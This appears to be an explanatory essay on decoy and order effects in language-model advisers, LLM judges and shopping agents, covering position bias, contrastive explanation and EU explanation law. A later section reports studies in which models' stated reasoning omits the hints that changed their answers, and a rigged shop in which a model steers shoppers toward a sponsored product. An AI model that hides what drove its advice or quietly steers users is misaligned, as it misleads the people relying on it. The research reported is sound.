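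All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the description suggested pleasure rather than practicality, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. Sensitivity to the description didn't vary consistently with model size. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen. When Sun and colleagues switched on reasoning in the four Qwen models, sensitivity rose significantly in two and didn't fall in the others.

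But a good adviser should often have this kind of sensitivity. One of the practical descriptions was of a routine replacement "without overpaying", which tells the adviser what the shopper wants. A description that reveals less about the shopper's wishes, such as paying with a gift card, had a much smaller effect. A model that infers more from remarks like "without overpaying" may be giving better advice, so these results don't show that decoy effects would also persist when models reason.

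Sun and colleagues also found that the descriptions had the largest effect when the model had no clear preference without them, just as added labels mostly changed Jev's answer on contested texts. Earlier problems in the conversation also affected the models' choices. Sun and colleagues showed seven of the models eight shopping problems, without answers, before a plain ninth one. The models chose the premium product in the ninth problem 49% of the time when all eight had suggested practicality, and 74% of the time when all eight had suggested pleasure. An adviser's recommendation could therefore depend on lists the user looked at earlier, as well as on the current one.

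### Do models shift as their users would?

Even when a model's choices move in the same direction as people's, the cause may be different. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that a pleasurable context makes people care less about price and more about quality. They varied the price and quality of the premium product to estimate how much weight ten of the models gave to each. Only 26% of the combinations of model and type of description showed both predicted changes, 12% showed the opposite of both, and the rest showed one without the other. A model whose choices match people's for a different reason might agree with its users on the products tested and then diverge from them when prices change.

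Giving a model more information about its user doesn't reliably solve this. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins. Over 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.20. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the ways the twins misrepresent people. They also report that in an earlier study, twins built from the same data reproduced only about half the experimental effects found in humans. So we can't assume that an AI adviser is as susceptible to decoys as the particular user it advises.

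The effects also differ in size. In Huber and colleagues' original experiment, a decoy raised the favoured option's share by 9 percentage points on average. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, it raised GPT-4's choice of the more expensive product by 38 points and its choice of the cheaper one by 5. The comparison is rough because the products and prompts were different. But if GPT-4 had been advising those students, a decoy would probably have switched its recommendation to the more expensive product for many who would have stuck with the cheaper one themselves.

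## What the order of the list does to language models' choices

An order effect, such as recommending X from the list "X, Y" but Y from the list "Y, X", is harder to defend than menu dependence. When someone adds Z to the list, the adviser may learn something from it, a norm may stop forbidding an option, or a saver may have more to miss out on. Rearranging the list does none of this, because the options stay the same.

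The exception is an order that carries information. A treatment guideline may list the drugs to try first at the top, and a search engine sorts its results by relevance. If a patient pastes the guideline's list into a prompt, the adviser can reasonably treat a drug's high place as evidence for it. We can check this explanation by telling the adviser that we shuffled the list, much as we checked the diner's inference from frogs' legs. If this explanation is right, the adviser's preference for the top should disappear. The order adds no information if the adviser can already see what the list is sorted by, as when a website sorts funds by fee and also prints each fee. If firms pay for high places, the order mainly shows which firms paid.

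When a list is sorted, it is hard to tell whether a chooser is responding to the information about an option or to its position. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), language models and people chose among titles that others had recommended. Some lists ran from most to least popular, so the popular titles were also at the top. Others were in random order, which let the researchers measure the effect of position alone. Most of the models chose almost evenly from every position, while people showed a larger bias. The researchers infer that position explains more of the popular titles' success among people than among models, but they treat this as provisional until an experiment controls for the difference in bias.

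A model can also use the order of the list to break a tie. If X and Y are equally good, picking the one listed first is no worse for the user than tossing a coin. But a seller who learned of this habit could win every tie by getting listed first.

### Place and label

Many lists label the first option "A", so a model that favours the first option may be responding to the letter. Suppose being first adds 0.2 to an option's log-odds and the label A adds 0.3. In an ordinary list, the first option has an advantage of 0.5. If we swap the labels, so that the first option is B and the second is A, the first option's advantage is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The average of the two advantages, 0.2, is the effect of position, and half the difference between them, 0.3, is the effect of the label.

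In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave the highest numbers to the earliest options in long numbered lists. The models still chose mostly from the early part of the list, so the main cause was an option's position rather than a preference for low numbers.

An order effect can also occur without labels. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested Laya, a small model that scores each option directly and never writes a letter or number. They asked it 951 questions with the options in several orders, and its answer changed at least once for 25.8% of the questions. Laya's developers had noted in their code that when a list contained the same option five times, the raw scores spread over 3.59 points. Before rescaling, that gap gives odds of about 36 to 1 between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring copies.

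### Swapping two answers

In the most common test of order effects, a model judges two answers, then judges them again in the opposite order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses this test on 419 pairs from LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the same test for recent judges on two other sets, RewardBench and JudgeBench. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained advertising. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four older open models compared answers to 194 open-ended prompts.

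| Judge | What it compared | Verdicts that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | RewardBench | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | JudgeBench | 9.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | LLMBar | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | LLMBar | 32.0% |
| Average of eight judges | Answers with advertising | 31.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Open-ended answers | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | Open-ended answers | 47.3% |
| Yi 1.5 | Open-ended answers | 53.4% |
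| Gemma 2 | Open-ended answers | 78.8% |

The four older models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts overall, which is more than random errors alone could produce. If a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability p each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, its verdicts disagree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's figure fits the second formula if q is about 0.88. The figures for Llama and Qwen are below 50%, so they could come from random errors, a milder bias or both.

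The rows don't rank the judges fairly, because the pairs differ in difficulty. Awuni and colleagues asked people to compare 400 of their pairs, and the two annotators they retained agreed on only two thirds of them. When answers are that close, judges have less basis for choosing between them. On the same LLMBar pairs, Yang and colleagues found that more accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, with a correlation of −0.96 across eight judges. But accuracy did not remove the effect. MiniMax-M2.7, the newest of the four MiniMax releases they tested, had the highest rate of changed verdicts among the four.

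A swap test also needs a comparison with identical repeats, because some verdicts change even when the order stays the same. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), where models compared edited images, the judge Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% when the researchers repeated the question in the same order.

Repeating a question with the options in the same order can make a model's choice look reliable even when it depends on that order, because a model that always picks the second option gives the same answer every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 80 pairs of answers ten times each and gave the same verdict all ten times for 92.5% of them. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the same model's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of those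 pairs, and the first in both orders for only one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judges and 541,000 judgments, found that high consistency between repeats often hides a severe position bias.

### Shopping agents

Swapping the order of the options can matter just as much when a model acts as a shopper. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built ABxLab, a system that alters web pages before an AI agent reads them. They gave the agent two products, open in separate browser tabs, and told it to put the best one in the shopping cart. Across 17 models and more than 80,000 trials, they measured how the order in which the agent viewed the products affected its choice.

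When the products had their real ratings and prices, viewing order had a significant effect on only four models. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it saw it first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. When Cherep and colleagues gave both products the same rating and price, the effect was significant for 13 models, and 12 of those favoured the product they saw second. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from being 2 points less likely to choose a product it saw first to being 47 points less likely. Thirty people who chose between the original pairs showed an effect of 4 points, which was not significant.

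A smaller experiment tested six models on 20 sets of three products. For five of the models, being listed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 21 to 37 percentage points. For the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4, the drop was 16 points and was not statistically significant.

GPT-5's results in the two experiments seem to conflict. It was 17 points more likely to choose the product it saw first from a pair, but 31 points less likely to choose the first of three. This may be because "first" meant different things. In the pairs, the agent saw the right-hand tab first. If that also happened with three tabs, the first product in the list would have been the last one the agent saw. To find out which matters, an experimenter would have to vary the place on the page and the viewing order separately.

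### Long lists

Lin and colleagues found that models chose more often from the start of a list as the list got longer. They gave models between 5 and 160 options and asked them to find, for example, the right diagnosis or the passage that answers a question. They spread the right answers evenly over the list, so an unbiased model would choose from the first fifth about 20% of the time. With 160 diagnoses, Qwen3-30B did so 46% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Llama 3.1 (8B) 81%.

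To see how this harmed accuracy, the researchers recorded which wrong option a model favoured when the right answer was missing, then inserted the right answer at different places in the list. The later they inserted it, the less often the model switched to it. A model could therefore choose a mediocre treatment near the start of a long list over a good one near the end, even if it would prefer the good one in a direct comparison.

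Prompt length alone doesn't explain the decline. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed Llama's accuracy by at most 2 points at finding passages, but lowered it by up to 8.5 points at diagnosis. Lin and colleagues also measured how much attention the models gave each part of the list. Phi-4-mini gave more attention to the later options but still chose the earlier ones.

GPT-5.4 did much better, but its diagnostic accuracy still fell from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. This decline doesn't by itself show an order effect, since a longer list also contains more wrong answers.

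### How much bias remains in newer models

On questions with a right answer, the bias has become much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models about 14,000 four-option exam questions. They tested each model with the right answer always first, then always second, third and fourth. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. The last column uses smaller samples of translated questions.

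| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, worst other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less bias, but apart from the smallest model, which is noticeably more biased, their results show no clear trend with size. A brief instruction to reason step by step helped more consistently than size did. They describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune. The labels stayed in alphabetical order, so their figures combine the effects of an option's position and its label.

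These figures can hide many changed answers. Suppose a model gets one question right only when the answer comes first and another right only when it comes last. Its accuracy is the same for both places, although both of its answers depend on the order. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes that a model can be sensitive to order without having an overall preference for a place. Laya's accuracy differed by only 10.1 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last, but reordering changed its answer on more than 20% of the questions.

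*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models on questions about long videos. A weak model, Phi-3.5-Vision, chose the first of five options up to 8 points more often than that option was correct. Every more capable model was within 1.4 points, which suggests that this bias disappears above a certain level of ability. But models at every level, including the strongest, chose the last option too rarely. Phi-3.5-Vision favored the first option only when it replied with a bare letter, not when it used the answer format that the prompt requested.

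How much the order of options affects Claude Sonnet 5 depends on the question. When one answer in a pair was better, swapping the order changed 6 to 10% of its verdicts. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked it and three other models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Yazan told the models there was no right answer and turned reasoning off. Swapping the options reversed nearly half of the clear choices made by Claude Sonnet 5 and by Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 (31B) were barely affected, so questions of this kind don't always produce large order effects.

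Reasoning may also help less when there is no right answer. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to reason before choosing a portfolio, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 (8B), and also rose in Ministral 3 and Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 (8B) it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning generally made the models' choices more decisive, which could have magnified the bias. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a model may also use its reasoning to justify a choice that the order has already influenced. This may not apply to today's strongest models, but the exam results don't rule it out for pension advice, where the best choice depends on the saver.

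Order matters most when the options are close. Reordering the options changed Laya's answers to 54% of the questions in the third where it was least confident, compared with 8% in the third where it was most confident. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that a simple statistical test of a judge's internal state just before its first verdict could help predict whether swapping the answers would change that verdict. An adviser's developer could therefore identify in advance many of the recommendations that reordering might change.

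### Why the direction differs

Some models favour the first option and others the last, so no single correction would suit them all. The older models that Awuni and colleagues tested as judges chose the first answer 78% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second. The effect of order can also change with the task. Li and colleagues found that models usually did best on exam questions when the right answer came first. But when the same models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, they did best if that document was near the beginning or the end.

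Training is one cause, because a model can learn to favour the positions where right answers appear more often in its training examples. Khan and L tested this by training two copies of Laya on the same 2,818 examples. Reordering the options then changed 11.4% of answers in the copy trained on the original order and 7.2% in the copy trained on shuffled options. A third copy used a layout that gives all the options the same position numbers and blocks attention between them. Reordering changed only 0.5% of its answers, so the model's design matters too.

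Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Li and colleagues added five solved questions to the prompt, the gap between DeepSeek V3.2's best and worst positions grew from 1.6 to 10.1 points. They suspect the right answers in such examples may not be spread evenly over the labels.

### How an order effect can look like a decoy effect

Adding Z to the top of a list also moves X from first to second place and Y from second to third. If the adviser's choices depend on position, the odds of it choosing X over Y can change even though Z's content had no influence.

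Suppose an adviser thinks X and Y are equally good and gives each a strength of 1. Z is a worse version of X and has a strength of 0.1. The adviser doubles the strength of whichever option is listed second, then picks each option with probability proportional to its strength.

| List | P(X) | P(Y) | P(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 33% | 67% | – |
| Y, X | 67% | 33% | – |
| **Average of both orders** | **50%** | **50%** | – |
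| Z, X, Y | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| Z, Y, X | 32% | 65% | 3% |
| X, Z, Y | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| Y, Z, X | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| X, Y, Z | 32% | 65% | 3% |
| Y, X, Z | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| **Average of all six orders** | **47%** | **47%** | **5%** |

List order alone can produce what looks like a strong attraction effect. An experimenter who compared only "X, Y" with "Z, X, Y", where Z is an inferior version of X, would see X rise from 33% to 65%, which violates regularity. But the adviser never compared Z with X, and a decoy resembling Y would have produced the same result. Putting Z at the end of the list would have left the odds between X and Y unchanged.

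Full permutation means using every order of each menu equally often. X and Y then appear equally often in each position, so a preference for a position can't favour either of them. In the example, averaging correctly gives even odds on both menus. If the adviser really preferred X because Z was worse, X would still have better odds than Y after averaging.

Three options have six possible orders, but a test can use fewer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) proposes using a set of orders in which each option appears in each place equally often. The simplest way is to rotate the list, as Khan and L did with short lists, which gives "X, Y, Z", "Y, Z, X" and "Z, X, Y". These three orders are enough for the adviser in the table, but not for one that ignores Z and always picks whichever of X and Y comes later. That adviser picks Y in two of the three rotations, compared with one of the two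 orders of the original pair. Adding Z therefore seems to raise Y's share from 50% to 67%, even though the adviser ignores Z. If all six orders were used, Y's share would stay at 50%.

Testing every order of the list can still mislead us if we average the probabilities and the bias grows with the length of the list, as Lin and colleagues found it does. Suppose an adviser prefers X to Y by 3 to 1 and ignores order on a short list. On a long list, it has the same preference but multiplies the odds of whichever of the two comes first by 9. X's odds against Y are then 27 to 1 when X comes first and 1 to 3 when Y does. Counting only choices between the two, X's share averages 61% on the long list, compared with 75% on the short one, so the added options seem to have weakened the preference. Averaging the log-odds instead gives odds of 3 to 1 on both lists.

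## Explaining a recommendation that another list would have changed

An experimenter can run both menus in every order and see what adding Z did, but a saver sees only one list, one recommendation and perhaps a few sentences of reasons. If the adviser recommends Y, she may ask why it chose Y rather than X. An answer to such a question is a *contrastive explanation*. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that a good one cites a difference between the two cases, meaning something in the history of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of what didn't. For two pension funds, the obvious differences are features of the funds, such as their fees.

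Such features can be the whole explanation if the adviser scores each fund separately, but not if it would have recommended X without Z, because X and Y have the same features on both lists. "Y beats X because of these features of X and Y" may name features that the adviser weighed, but it leaves out why the same features led to Y with Z listed and to X without it.

A saver who knew about the switch would instead ask why the AI recommended Y from this list when it would have recommended X from the shorter one. Facts that are true of both lists can't explain that difference. But she can't ask the question unless someone tells her that the shorter list would have led to a different recommendation.

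### Three ways to explain one recommendation

In the earlier regret example, fund X gains £8 if interest rates fall and £2 if they rise. In the same two cases, fund Y gains £4 or £5, and fund Z gains nothing or £9. An adviser that uses minimax regret recommends X when only X and Y are listed, but Y when all three are. It could explain recommending Y in at least three ways.

| What the explanation cites | What the adviser tells the saver |
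|---|---|
| Features of the pair | "Y never gains less than £4, but X could gain only £2." |
| The rule and the option that tipped it | "We recommend the fund with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best fund listed. Z gains £9 if rates rise, so X could leave you £7 behind. Y never leaves you more than £4 behind." |
| Menus that would reverse the advice | "Without Z, we would recommend X. We would also recommend X if Z gained less than £6 when rates rise." |

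Both facts in the pair explanation are true, and they help a cautious saver decide whether Y suits her. But they are reasons for choosing Y under a different rule, one that picks the option whose worst result is least bad. That rule picks Y from both lists, so if she used this explanation to predict what the adviser would recommend from X and Y alone, she would be wrong.

The rule explanation is true, and it is complete for this list, since anyone can redo the arithmetic. But it leaves out the fact that X would have won if Z had not been listed. The saver would have to recalculate the shortfalls without Z to find this out, and few people would do that.

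She learns this at once from the statement about other menus. If she has already ruled out Z, that statement is the most useful of the three, because it shows her that the advice depends on a fund she would never buy. But she can't judge from it whether the dependence is sensible. For a language model with no stated rule, this may be the best explanation available, and it is available only if someone has run the model on the shorter list.

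The adviser could combine the last two by saying, "We recommend the fund that keeps you closest to the best one listed. That is Y, because Z could gain £9. If you wouldn't consider Z, we recommend X." This lets the saver decide whether Z should count.

If a list has eight funds besides X and Y, there are 256 possible menus that contain both, too many for the adviser to explain each one. The adviser can reasonably report only the smallest change that would reverse the advice. Finding it takes some care, because several options can have the same effect. Suppose two funds both have Z's payoffs. Removing only one changes nothing, since the other still sets the best result at £9. The adviser returns to X only when both are removed. A program that removed options one at a time would therefore wrongly report that no unchosen fund had mattered.

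If the adviser's answers vary between runs, comparing one answer with Z listed and one without doesn't show that Z made the difference. An honest statement would compare frequencies, for example that the adviser recommended X in 70 of 100 runs without Z and in 40 of 100 with it.

### Explaining and justifying

Explaining advice means saying what produced it, whereas justifying it means giving reasons that support it. The pair explanation doesn't identify what produced the advice, but it may still justify it. Suppose the saver needs a gain of at least £4 on every £100 to pay a bill next year. Only Y guarantees that, so she has an excellent reason to choose it, even though the adviser never considered the bill.

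The same can happen with a decoy. Suppose adding a worse version of Y to the list makes a language model switch its recommendation from X to Y. The model then writes that Y offers a better guaranteed return. This reason is true and supports the choice, but it didn't lead the model to choose Y.

A justification is enough for a saver who can check it and knows what she wants. The saver with the bill, for example, can confirm for herself that Y covers it. We similarly accept advice from experienced doctors who can't trace where their hunches come from, provided the reasons they give hold up when checked.

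Most people ask for advice because they can't easily check it, and a fluent adviser can find something to say for almost any option. If the two interest-rate outcomes are equally likely, X gains £5 on average and Y gains £4.50. The model could have recommended X and cited the higher average just as truthfully as it cited the guarantee. So a sound justification is weak evidence that the advice was good, unless the saver stated her priorities before the adviser answered. This is why the earlier test for a switch required a reason that the person advised would accept and that actually caused the switch. A true explanation also helps the saver predict how the adviser will respond to the next list, and may reveal that a seller planted an option.

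### Choosing only what can be defended

*Choosing for the Right Reasons* (Ridout, 2021) presents an economic model of a person whose need to justify a choice affects what he chooses. He has one ranking that reflects what he wants and a set of other rankings, called *justifications*, that he considers acceptable to act on. From any menu, he keeps each option that ranks first under at least one justification, then picks the one he wants most.

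In an example loosely based on an experiment, someone wants money for himself but doesn't want to look selfish. The possible options are X, a 50% chance of $10 for himself; Y, a certain $6 for a charity; and Z, a 25% chance of $24 for the charity. He can choose X over Y and claim to like risk, or choose X over Z and claim to dislike it. When all three are available, neither excuse works, because someone who likes risk would take Z and someone who dislikes it would take Y. If he then chooses Y, adding Z has reversed his choice between X and Y, as in the opening example of menu dependence.

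An adviser that earns commission could behave in the same way. Suppose it profits from fund X, which scores 4 for cheapness and 4 for expected returns, while Y scores 8 and 2, and Z scores 2 and 8. Suppose also that the adviser can defend any weighting of cheapness against returns. X beats Y if returns get more than two thirds of the weight, and beats Z if cheapness gets more than two thirds. No single weighting puts X above both. With equal weights, for example, X scores 4 while Y and Z score 5. The adviser can therefore justify recommending X when the only alternative is Y or the only alternative is Z, but not when both are listed. Here the longer list improves the advice because it stops the adviser from justifying X. Asking the saver for her weights before showing the adviser any funds would prevent it from choosing weights to favor X, whichever funds were listed.

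In Ridout's model, adding options can remove a defence but never create one, since an option that ranks first on a long menu also ranks first on every shorter menu that includes it. The model therefore can't produce the attraction effect, provided every justification ranks a decoy below the option that beats it. Suppose the chooser takes X over Y, and then a worse version of Y is added. Any ranking that put X above Y still puts X first, so he can still defend choosing X. If he secretly wanted Y but couldn't defend choosing it, adding the decoy doesn't make Y defensible. Simonson's students, who responded more strongly to decoys when they expected to justify their choices, must have been using a different kind of defence, in which being better than the decoy is itself a reason to choose an option.

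What an observer infers about a person's motive from their choices can depend on which excuses the observer assumes people may use. Ridout discusses a filmgoer who can watch film A alone, film B alone, or film A beside a disabled stranger. When offered two of these at a time, he chooses A alone over B alone, B alone over A with the stranger, and A with the stranger over A alone. From all three, he picks B alone. The natural reading is that he wants to avoid the stranger, but does so only when a different film gives him an excuse. Under an earlier, more general model, the same choices are equally consistent with preferring to sit with the stranger. Ridout excludes that reading by assuming that each justification must be a complete and consistent ranking.

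Perfectly consistent choices are no more revealing, because they fit both a chooser who follows his own preferences and one who wants the opposite but has only one acceptable ranking to act on. Ridout recommends attributing as many choices as possible to preference, and proves that exactly one ranking does this best whenever the model fits the data. That is a sensible default, but it can't show that an adviser that always recommends the cheapest fund was built to save people money.

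Inconsistent choices can also mislead an auditor. The adviser with the commission recommends X when it is paired with either of the other funds, but not when all three are listed. The adviser that prefers middle fees does the same with the cheapest fund, but because of an odd but open rule rather than a hidden interest. To tell the two advisers apart, an auditor would need evidence other than their choices, such as their instructions or commission agreements.

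### Whether models mention what moved them

A language model's stated reasons are one possible source of such evidence, if they report what influenced the answer. Researchers call reasons that do this *faithful*. Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that stated reasons were often unfaithful. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model solved examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

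Models that reason at length before answering did better, but their reasoning still usually left out what had changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

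Another 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by Arcuschin and colleagues, used ordinary questions without planted hints. The researchers asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The researchers classed 13% of question pairs as rationalised in this way for GPT-4o mini, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

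The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible. One measures how often it contradicts itself on factual questions, and the other measures how often it discloses an influence that changed its answer. A model can be hard to sway and still fail to disclose what does sway it. Neither experiment added an unchosen option to a list, so the results don't show how often a model would mention a decoy. They give a developer reason to test for a decoy's influence instead of relying on the model's own account.

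An explanation can also fully match a recommendation when the conversation left out the information that should have decided it. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, built a small artificial shop in which one model asks a simulated shopper a question and another recommends one of two products. The recommending model had no information about which product was sponsored. In one condition, the experimenter told the questioning model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and avoid its rival's. The recommending model then chose the sponsored product in 70% of 40 cases, compared with 40% after a neutral question. Twelve of the changes left the simulated shopper worse off, and none left the shopper better off.

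A separate model judged 20 of these conversations without access to the shopper's real priorities or the sponsor's identity. It found that none of them covered the trade-off between the products. It also rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with the visible evidence, including five that left the shopper substantially worse off by the experiment's measure.

In Li's headphone example, headphones B are more comfortable than A, the two have equal battery life, and A is much better on a third feature. The questioner asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about comfort and one who cares most about the third feature both answer "comfort", and both get B. But A is worth more to the shopper who cares most about the third feature (0.76, against about 0.52 for B), while B is worth more to the other shopper (0.80, against 0.53 for A). The explanation "You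 said comfort mattered more, and B is more comfortable" is true for both shoppers, but it is a good justification only for the one who cares most about comfort.

These results come from a rigged setting. When Li merely told the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product and asked it to stay helpful, no choice changed. The experiment also can't show a menu effect, because it had only two products. But it does show the limits of checking whether reasons match a recommendation. The judge caught the problem only because it was separately told to look for missing trade-offs. The pair explanation of fund Y would also pass a check that only compares the reasons with the recommendation.

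### When the model writes the list

The explanations so far assume that the saver can read the list. But people often ask an assistant a broader question, such as which hiking jacket to buy, and the model supplies the options itself. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, call these options a *generated set*. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five product categories, repeated every request 40 times, and collected 1,200 lists. The models had no access to web search.

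Five brands of cordless drill, including DeWalt and Bosch, appeared in every list for that category. Several large brands never appeared, including Craftsman and Black+Decker in drills and L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer in jackets. When the researchers described a shopper's needs and budget, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When they used phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models evidently had information about both brands but seldom listed them without specific cues.

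A menu-dependent adviser's shortlist can change even when the question stays the same. Suppose a brand like Craftsman makes the shortlist 35% of the time and is never the final choice, but its presence always changes the recommendation from X to Y. Then 35% of shoppers who type identical words will get Y and the rest will get X. Neither group can see what caused the difference unless the adviser shows them the shortlist.

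Showing the shortlist helps only if the model chose from it. A model could settle on Y first and then list a few weaker rivals, and the reader would wrongly think Y had won a real comparison. Asking the model which brands it considered doesn't solve this, because its answer may not reflect how it chose. A developer can avoid much of the problem by having one call write a shortlist, storing it, and having a second call choose from it. Someone can then test the statement "without Z, we would recommend X" by removing Z from the stored list and running the second call again.

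That record still wouldn't explain why some brands never reached the list. Malthouse and colleagues found that a brand's prominence in the models' answers correlated most strongly with how often people searched for it on Google. Advertising spending added little once they considered several measures together. They warn that these correlations don't show what causes a brand to appear. A shopper who learns why DeWalt beat Bosch may therefore have no way to learn why Craftsman wasn't compared with either.

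### What European law requires

No EU rule mentions the effect of an unchosen option, so whether the law covers it depends on the scope of general duties to explain. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading ruling on those words is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The assessment company told her it had given certain personal data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested she was creditworthy.

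The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from giving one. If the actual assessment differed from the one described to her, the company also had to explain how it reached the actual result.

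The phrase "actually applied" seems to rule out the pair explanation, which describes a procedure that the adviser didn't use. If a company ranks people by a rule that compares each with the others on the list, that comparison is part of the procedure, and the explanation should mention it. But the Court also suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A rejected job applicant might then be told that two more years of experience would have put her first. That could be true without telling her that she ranked first until someone with a CV similar to her rival's, but weaker, was added to the list.

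Explaining the effect of that CV could disclose someone else's data. The Court ruled that a company that objects on this ground, or claims trade secrets, must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. A regulator might let the applicant know that another application reversed the ranking without revealing whose it was.

However, the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It usually won't cover a recommendation that a saver is free to ignore. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the same court treated a credit score as a decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on it, so recommendations that an employer or bank routinely follows may also qualify.

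The EU's AI Act may give people a right to an explanation even when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but that list doesn't include ordinary shopping advice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

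If adding a third applicant reversed the order of the other two, it would be hard to deny that this was a main element of the decision. But an organisation that never tested for the effect could leave it out and sincerely believe its explanation was complete. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, the organisation should disclose the third applicant's effect, because people can't object to a planted rival they don't know about. The wording of Article 86 doesn't settle whether this disclosure is required.

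It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and none of its exceptions covers Article 86. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. As of December 2026, the right formally applies, but the rule that determines which systems it covers does not. Under the same amendment, the Act will bind operators of high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This supports reading the right as largely dormant until then, though the amendment doesn't say so directly.

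EU consumer law instead requires general information about rankings. Under Directive (EU) 2019/2161, websites that let consumers search different sellers' offers must disclose the main parameters that determine the ranking and their relative importance. Search engines are exempt. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. These rules probably cover a shopping assistant built into a marketplace, but it is less clear whether they cover a standalone chatbot.

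A site that minimised regret would have to disclose the rule, because its main parameter would be how far each offer falls short of the best one listed, but it wouldn't have to tell a particular shopper that Z had changed her recommendation. If a language model responds to decoys without any stated rule, the other products listed may be an important parameter in practice, but the provider can't disclose this until it discovers it.

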